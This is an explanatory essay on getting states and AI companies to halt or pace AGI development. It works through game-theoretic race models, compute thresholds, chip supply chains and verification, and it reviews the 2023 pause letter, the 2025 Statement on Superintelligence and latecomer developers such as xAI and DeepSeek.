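# Getting states and companies to delay or forgo AGI: distrust, secret projects and verification

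## Why each party hesitates to stop first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as any AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in almost every field. People who fear AGI or superintelligence worry mainly that its makers will lose control of it, that someone will use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or that great powers will fight over who gets it first. Many of them therefore want development slowed or stopped. The usual objection is that a company or country that stops gives the lead to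 one that continues, and even people who share these fears take that objection seriously.

Supporters of delay mostly don't object to the AI already in use, but they want to stop further advances in general capability. For that to happen, the frontier companies, which build the most capable models at a given time (frontier models), would have to give up building their next model. Later entrants would have to stop trying to catch up. States would have to restrain the companies in their territory and forgo their own projects, which they might otherwise run in secret.

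A halt is an agreement to stop advancing general AI capabilities, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional halt, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes as a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports it. Pacing means slowing capability progress without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. An inspector can treat any new project past the agreed line as a breach of a halt, whereas pacing requires someone to judge whether a rival is going too fast, and rivals who start from different positions will disagree about the proper speed.

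### Training runs, compute and chips

Developers train a modern AI model by using a program to adjust the model's parameters, which are many billions of numbers, until the model does well on an enormous body of examples and exercises. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Compute is the computing power used to train a model or to run it afterwards. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. For example, suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of these chips, working for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

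Most proposals to halt or pace AI development rely on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule forbids training or requires monitoring. They use compute because FLOP, unlike "general capability", can be counted. But a fixed threshold becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If, for example, the compute needed halved every year, then after three years a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would let through a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

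Compute comes mainly from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres, and few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, chiefly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. The fast memory beside each processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China is building its own supply chain, with Huawei as its best-known chip designer. AGI therefore has, for now, a physical bottleneck that outsiders can monitor and restrict. Roussel and colleagues treat the contest as one between two states, citing this concentration of computing infrastructure and the concentration of talent.

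The United States already uses its control over chip supply to hold China back. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo describes American policy as an effort to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, and warns that it risks conflict and may undo progress towards a global framework for AI safety. The Chinese government therefore has some reason to suspect that a proposal to count chips for safety has the same purpose.

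### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stop or to race. The numbers in the table are illustrative and show how much a state likes each outcome, on a scale with no real unit.

| | The other state stops | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 4 | 1 |

If the other state stops, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If the other state races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the other state does. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher David Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about the dangers of an "intelligence explosion",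 a rapid cycle in which AI systems design better AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) quotes him as saying the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

Now let the two states sign an agreement to stop, and suppose that each can detect cheating by the other in time with probability *d*. Detection sends both back to the race, where each gets 1. A cheat who escapes detection gets 4. Cheating against an honest partner is then worth

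*d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4 = 4 − 3*d*,

while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Restraint pays as soon as 4 − 3*d* is no greater than 3, that is, once *d* reaches 1/3. No court or world government comes into this. The only penalty is that the other side starts racing again.

The one-in-three chance of detection needed for restraint depends partly on how much a party gains by racing alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout", a dash for a decisive lead, is too easy and too tempting. In the example, his view implies a much larger payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9*d*, and restraint needs a detection probability of at least 7/9, or 78 per cent.

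Detection counts only if it comes in time. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact, whereas a state that had secretly brought about an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any later sanction. False alarms also raise the required detection probability. If an honest state faces a probability *f* of a mistaken accusation that restarts the race, honesty is worth 3 − 2*f*, and the required detection probability rises to (1 + 2*f*)/3, which is 40 per cent when *f* is 10 per cent.

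The figure of 1/3 assumes that the partner is honest, but the partner might be cheating too. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 if its partner is honest. If its partner cheats, it gets 1, as in an open race, if it finds out in time and 0 if it does not, so its expected payoff is *d*. If both cheat, they race and get 1 each. A state that thinks its partner is honest with probability *p* therefore does better to comply only if *p* is at least (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). At *d* = 1/3, it must be certain that its partner is honest. At *d* = 1/2, even odds are enough, and at *d* = 4/5, a one-in-eight chance is enough. Better detection therefore makes cheating less profitable and also lets a state comply with less trust in its partner.

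How inspectors work largely determines *d*. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish centre for research on nuclear disarmament, compared 31 arms control agreements. It lists the features that affect whether a treaty can deter cheating: the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether the parties or an independent body do the inspecting, and whether inspections happen automatically or on request. The corresponding methods for AI differ between declared and hidden data centres.

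The argument so far assumed that a state would most like to race alone. If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2 and the others stay the same, a state gets 3 from stopping and 2 from racing when the other stops, and 0 from stopping and 1 from racing when the other races. Neither choice dominates any longer. If a state believes that the other will stop with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from stopping and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so stopping is at least as good if *p* is at least 1/2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and are tempted to settle for a rabbit each. Both states now most want to stop together, but they can fail to do so because each doubts that the other will stop.

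### How dangerous each side thinks AGI is

The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2 when a state comes to think that its own project might destroy it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models how this payoff depends on the risk. Each side gets 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If someone builds it, there is a probability *q* of doom, which harms each side by *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses as much. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Racing against a rival that has stopped is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is less than the 0 from joint restraint whenever *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

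The post answers a claim by Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI restrictions, that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above one half, since a rival might build AGI secretly, get it right and win outright. The post correctly replies that the size of that loss doesn't affect the crossover point, because the crossover compares racing and stopping against a rival that has stopped. But the loss does affect how sure a state must be that its rival has stopped. With *q* at 20 per cent and doom nine times as bad as victory is good, the post's payoffs imply that a state must be about 44 per cent confident. If defeat is three times as bad as victory is good, the figure rises to about 62 per cent. Ash's fear is therefore a fair argument that an agreement needs good verification, though it does little to show that agreement is impossible.

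Roussel and colleagues reach a similar division with a fuller model. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause or to race. Racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins; pausing brings none, but it costs speed. The other ingredients are the gap between the two states, the advantage of winning, the cost of catastrophe relative to a safe win, and how uncertain the outcome is. Four situations can result:

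- When both sides put a low enough cost on catastrophe, both race. This is likeliest when they are neck and neck.
- When they rate the cost very high, both pause whatever the other does.
- In between, there is a range in which each pauses only if it trusts the other to.
- There is also a lopsided case in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard, seeing its chance, races.

For two equal states, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty, the model's payoff function implies that a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It would pause while its rival races only once that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between these values, its choice depends on whether it trusts the rival to pause. If victory is less complete, so that winning is worth 70 per cent as much, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. Pausing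 in this model is more attractive than permanent renunciation would be, because one of the two states still wins safely at the end.

The same preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, argues that states are coming to rate the danger higher. It cites polls (61 per cent of Americans in 2023 saw a risk to humanity), the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. These are signs of worry, but none of them measures how a head of government would weigh catastrophe against defeat, the ratio the model depends on.

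Abraham and colleagues are less hopeful, although their conclusion is compatible. In their game, exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and the countries choose only between an ordinary pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. They tend to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring speed until states have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

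Officials may know the risk and take it anyway. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a race could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. That prediction is plausible, but it concerns officials who expect the rival to race, so we can't infer from it what they would do if they could see that the rival had stopped.

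Stopping is harder when states disagree about the danger. Suppose one state rates racing alone at 2, because it fears its own project, and the other rates it at 4, because it has no such fear. The unworried state races whatever the other does. The worried state can work this out, so it races too, getting 1 instead of the 0 it would get by holding back. One sceptical party is enough to break an arrangement that everybody else would keep, and Shulman and Armstrong expected the parties with the most optimistic estimates or the most cavalier attitudes to risk to take the lead. Persuading a rival of the danger and verifying its conduct are therefore partial substitutes, because a rival that needs a great deal of watching while it is unworried needs less once it is frightened.

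### Racing to the Precipice

So far each party has had two choices, but real developers can also keep racing while spending more or less on safety. The standard treatment of this trade-off between speed and safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

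The ceiling *µ* determines how much skill matters relative to recklessness. When it is large, differences in ability usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when it is small, a team can overtake more skilled rivals by taking risks.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team may know its budget and staff but not how hard AGI is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *se* to the team, where *s* is the probability that the AI works and *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's success. But the team also adds a risk *ε* to the wins it would have had anyway, which with *n* equal teams are 1/*n* of all cases. Gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is then 1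 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero at full safety, so more teams and more enmity both raise the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues derive formulas for two further cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which each team knows every team's. Putting numbers into the three formulas gives these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Ceiling *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everybody's |
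|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team in that position cannot tell when a rival is close behind, so it has no particular reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if that capability is low. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but it must cut its precautions just enough that the runner-up does not find it worthwhile to overtake. Its safety level is the capability gap between the two divided by the enmity, *e*, so a small gap leaves little safety. In the table, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge at low enmity but more dangerous in the last row. Additional teams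 generally raise the risk, but they lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for enough, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.

These percentages are not forecasts. The score *c* − *s* assumes that carelessness always makes a team faster. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader objected that a team needs some safety for its systems to be effective at all. If that is right, very low values of *s* would no longer give a team an advantage. The model also has no option of not building, and no agreement that anyone could keep or break. It describes the race to which the parties would return if a halt collapsed.

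### Would inspection make matters worse?

Verification might seem self-defeating if knowledge of rivals' progress raises the danger, because inspectors who confirm that a state is observing a halt may also learn how close it is to AGI. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, in line with the earlier model, that a moratorium would be stable in a wider range of cases if there were more uncertainty about who is ahead.

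However, the model supports only weak conclusions about inspection. The dangerous knowledge in the model is knowledge of capability, whereas inspectors check compliance, which the model doesn't cover because its teams have made no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach, and they mention agreements as a way to move the teams away from the dangerous equilibrium. The safe extreme in their table also requires each team to be ignorant of its own capability as well as everyone else's. No inspection regime can bring that about, because states already know a fair amount about their own projects and something about their rivals'. Once they have that knowledge, more openness lowers the risk in some cases and raises it in others. For example, if inspection revealed a wide gap, the leader could take full precautions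 without losing its lead.

Some of the worry remains. If a laggard learns from inspection reports that it is only a few months behind, racing alone looks better to it than before. In the two-state example, suppose this raises the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 5. Restraint now requires a detection probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. An inspection regime with *d* = 0.6 is still well worth having, but one with *d* = 0.4 does harm, because 0.4 would have been enough if the inspectors had not revealed how close the laggard was.

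So the result counts against careless verification, and it implies that careful verification should reveal whether the other side is keeping the agreement and as little else as possible. *If you can't trust, then verify*, another forum post, describes a precedent in which American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked only whether each container held a banned missile. Game theory cannot settle whether inspectors could check a data centre this narrowly. That is a technical question, made harder because the same chips can serve permitted or forbidden purposes.

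### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The dispute predates these models. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, described two camps. Several writers had called for regulation to slow the development of generally intelligent software, to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, so if one country restrained its researchers, another would not. Some of them cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation efforts. Shulman asked how far that comparison holds, and his 2011 abstract with Stuart Armstrong lists the differences.

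Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when used, and deterrence has kept the great powers from using them since 1945, so one more nuclear state is a limited threat to the others. AI is dangerous even during development, because an accident in one country's laboratory could be a catastrophe for everyone. By this reasoning, states would gain more from controlling AI than they gained from controlling nuclear weapons. The nuclear record also provides little evidence about whether leaders will give up an advantage for safety. The Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they found this extremely improbable in informal calculations, so nobody had to choose between safety and the bomb.

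AGI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways that make agreement harder. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and despite the years between tests, the leader was never able to disarm the rest. Shulman and Armstrong argue that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into many generations of technology, and that a state that far ahead might safely disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. This is the reasoning behind the large payoff for racing alone. The concern persists in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which argues that the mere possibility of an intelligence explosion could set off an intense security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others less safe. AI is also useful in medicine and commerce at every stage of development before AGI, so a government that restricts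 it gives up visible benefits to avoid a danger its voters cannot see.

Inspectors can look for the rare radioactive materials and large, specialised, easily identified plants that nuclear weapons require. AI research, as the two saw it in 2011, needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so verification would require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers throughout every party's territory.

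Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power. The law article *AI regulation* treats rule-making itself as a contest. It expects fragmentation between America and Europe with occasional bursts of cooperation, rather than full harmonisation or the dominance of either one's rules. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI but still supports restraint. One of its proposals is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

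History partly supports the sceptics. Ted Greenwood, an arms control scholar quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue while the agreement lasted. But those agreements dealt with weapons whose makers did not expect to be the first victims. Greenwood's rule therefore describes what states do when racing alone has a payoff of 4, and may not hold if the payoff is 2.

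The 2011 argument about verification holds up only in part. Training a frontier model now takes thousands of scarce chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. These facilities are much more like the identifiable plants of a nuclear programme than Shulman and Armstrong had reason to expect. But algorithmic progress makes verification harder, because every improvement in method shrinks the installation a cheater would have to hide. This lowers the probability of detection, on which restraint depends, so an agreement that a state could safely sign while AGI needs a giant data centre may become unsafe to sign a few years later.

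## The 2023 pause letter and the developers who arrived after it

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. AI research in general could continue.

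The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Elon Musk. A few DeepMind employees signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and almost none of the signatories could have stopped a training run. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute showed 31,810 in August 2026.

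The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the companies wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. On that view the race was an assurance game, in which each party holds back if it can count on the others to do the same. Each party then needs a way to know what the others are doing, but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. Two days later, the institute answered that total training compute is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published the compute used for GPT-4, so only OpenAI knew where that threshold would lie.

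### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also agreed with parts of the letter, as Business Insider reported, and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. OpenAI may therefore have come close to observing the pause for a while without agreeing to it. Outsiders could not tell whether it had, because a company can train a model stronger than GPT-4 without calling it GPT-5.

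OpenAI's competitors were still trying to catch up. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training a model called Gemini, and introduced it in December, claiming better results than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) listed similar developments over the six months and compared the supposed pause to a starting gun.

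Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in the institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that companies admitted that the risks were massive and that a pause might be needed, but would not or could not say when or how they would slow down. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were caught in a "race to the bottom".

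Tegmark also told the journalist Reed Albergotti, in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal had been to let people ask whether to slow down without being taken for Luddites. This fits poorly with the letter's demand for an immediate stop, but he had some success in making that question easier to ask. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get the pause but might be winning a longer contest over public opinion.

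Musk's conduct did the most to make people suspicious of the letter. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) cites a Nevada business filing that lists Musk as director of X.AI Corporation and gives its founding date as 9 March 2023. The letter is dated 22 March. Three years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, an opposing lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to the courtroom reporters Lopatto and Robertson (2026). They write that he signed shortly before the company was incorporated, but according to the filing, it was founded before the letter was published.

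Musk may have signed in good faith. Someone can sincerely prefer that everybody stop and still prepare to race in case they don't, as a party that doubts the others would in an assurance game. But a rival cannot distinguish this from a plan to catch up while the leader stands still. The founder of a company with no model yet also gives up nothing by supporting a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

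### Objections to a pause

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported within days that the letter had divided AI's critics as well as its enthusiasts. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, and others thought it sensationalist and a distraction from present harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought it asked for too little, because making such systems safe might take decades. Bill Gates declined to sign, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* continued the argument that September with posts on the costs and benefits of slowing AI.

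One objection was that six months would achieve little. The institute partly conceded this. It hoped that the companies would use the time to agree on safer ways to proceed, but it accepted that the regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It argued that a pause would help to build the political will for them. Its precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA drew up rules for resuming them. Asilomar suggests that experts can make good use of a pause, but it is a weaker guide to getting AI companies to accept one, since those biologists mostly worked in universities on public grants and had no investors waiting for a product.

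Another objection is that progress builds up during a pause and then arrives all at once. Chip factories keep producing and researchers keep having ideas, so the first training run after the pause can be far larger and better than the last one before it. Suppose that, without a pause, the compute used in the largest runs would have grown fourfold a year and better methods would have made each FLOP three times as productive every year. Effective compute would then have grown by a factor of 12 a year, or about 3.5 over six months, and the first model after a six-month pause could use 3.5 times as much of it as the last model before. Ordinary growth would have brought the same increase by the same date, but through intermediate models in which developers might have noticed something going wrong. After a three-year pause, the same assumptions give a factor of more than 1,700.

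Limiting chips removes part of this jump. Tegmark suggested starting with them because few companies make the hardware, the installations draw megawatts of power and are visible from space, and suppliers could be required to know who their large customers are. Improvements in methods are harder to limit. Even with no new chips, a threefold annual improvement in methods compounds to a factor of 27 after three years. The objection is therefore weak against a six-month pause but much stronger against a long one that ends suddenly, which is an argument for ending a long pause in stages.

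The most common worry was that rivals would catch up. The institute replied that only a "very small pool of actors" could train such models and that six months was too short for others to close the gap. The reply was about right for 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) widely considered a match for GPT-4, was released 16 months after GPT-4. Tegmark considered the worry about China overblown. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down harder on its technology companies than Washington had, and would not let one of them build something that could overthrow the party. That is a reason to expect Beijing to control Chinese companies, but no assurance about a project the party controls itself.

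These replies conflict, though. The proposed pause was too short for rivals to catch up, but that also left too little time to build the institutions it was meant to make room for. A pause long enough to build them has to include the rivals.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, dropped the 2023 letter's fixed term. Bloomberg reported its launch on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

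| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **What would stop** | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| **For how long** | At least six months | Until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it |
| **Who would act** | All AI laboratories, or governments if they did not | Not specified |
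| **Verification** | Required, with no method given | Not mentioned |

The Statement's signatories disagree about how much they asked for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell described it as neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to the institute's press officer Chase Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Both descriptions fit the text. In practice, the Statement shifts the burden of proof. Under the 2023 letter, training could resume after six months unless somebody extended the pause, whereas under the Statement nothing resumes until scientists and the public are satisfied.

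The coalition is also wider, including the former presidential strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000, and the count had reached 134,015 by August 2026. A poll released with the Statement found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark preferred to say that 95 per cent did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to be everyone except the 5 per cent who supported the current lack of regulation, so it counts people who wanted some regulation, or had no opinion, as opponents of the race.

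Hardin gives the definition of superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Unlike "more powerful than GPT-4", this definition does not go out of date as models improve. But it is harder to check, because an inspector can count the FLOP in a training run but cannot tell in advance whether the resulting model will outperform all humans. Any enforceable version therefore needs a measurable limit well short of superintelligence. The definition would also seem to permit AGI, if AGI means matching skilled humans. A developer could then comply with the Statement and still own a system able to do the research that leads to superintelligence.

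In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States. No government had enacted such a ban by early October.

### Developers the letter could not have named

If the laboratories had signed the letter in March 2023, the signatories would still not have included several of the developers that mattered two years later. Musk's company, soon known as xAI, had no model at the time. In February 2025, 23 months after its incorporation, it released Grok 3 and claimed better results in mathematics, science and programming than the leading models of OpenAI and Google. Air Mail's *The View from Here* puts xAI's spending in mid-2025 at a billion dollars a month. SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired xAI in 2026.

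A latecomer can avoid repeating some of the leader's work by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, Musk admitted in court that xAI "partly" distils OpenAI's models, though it is unclear how much xAI gained from it. Distillation helps a follower approach the leader more than it helps anyone surpass the leader.

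DeepSeek began in July 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which already owned thousands of AI chips. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. It reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, started in the same month as the pause letter and released open-weight Kimi models in 2025 and 2026.

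Open weights further increase the number of potential developers, because each release gives later entrants a starting point that someone else paid for. The original developer can't recall the files. A compute threshold may also miss models built on these releases. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it, and another continues the training with 5 × 10²⁵ more, neither company has crossed a threshold of 10²⁶, but the final model has. To cover such cases, a rule would have to count the compute used to train a model and all the earlier models it was built from.

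Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, found in late 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months on an index combining many benchmarks. Benchmarks probably understate the lag in practical usefulness, because followers can tune their models to well-known tests. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 reply no longer holds if the lag is three months. If only the leaders stopped for six months, the followers could catch up halfway through and be ahead by the end. The followers might slow down without leaders to imitate, but a company asked to stop would be unlikely to risk its position on that.

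### How better methods wear down a threshold

Followers also catch up because reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five months after its release, DeepSeek released V3, which did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. A standard approximation of training compute, in FLOP, is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama.

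A single pair of models is a poor basis for an annual rate. This pair would imply an improvement of about 350x a year, largely because Meta had chosen a simple design that uses all its parameters all the time. Systematic estimates are lower but vary widely, from about 3x to about 60x a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to predict text equally well had fallen. It halved about every eight months, an improvement of a little under 3x a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 5.3x to 1.8x a year.

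The high estimates are based on the least compute any developer has used to reach a given score on broad tests of ability. They therefore include gains from better training data, distillation and extra training on particular skills, many of which barely show up in text prediction. They may also include some tuning to the tests. The high estimates are the relevant ones for a developer trying to reproduce an existing capability, who can use all of these methods. A secret project trying to go beyond anything yet built has no stronger model to distil, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide to its prospects.

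The choice of rate matters a great deal. If methods improve 3x a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). At 16x a year, the same tenfold reduction takes about 10 months, and at 60x, less than 7. The next table shows how many chips a developer would need to reach that capability in 100 days, assuming the chips are as fast and as fully used as in the earlier training-run example.

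| | 3x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| **After one year** | 9,600 | 1,800 | 480 |
| **After two years** | 3,200 | 110 | 8 |
| **After three years** | 1,100 | 7 | fewer than 1 |

The last column gives reason to doubt that the highest rate can last, since it implies that one chip could reproduce in about two weeks what now takes a giant data centre more than three months. But even the 110 chips in the middle column would be hard for an inspector to find, because they would fit in an ordinary server room.

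Suppose governments forbid training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and never change the limit. In the first year, the rule stops anyone from going beyond what 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve. But if training methods become 3x more efficient each year, then after 2.1 years a developer just under the limit can build what would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. The rule then slows development instead of halting it, at a pace nobody chose. To hold capabilities at the original level, governments would have to lower the limit every year by the same factor as methods improve. If that factor were 16x, two cuts would bring the limit to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Far more companies and universities can afford runs of that size, so inspectors would have many more places to watch. Any treaty built on a threshold therefore needs a procedure for lowering it.

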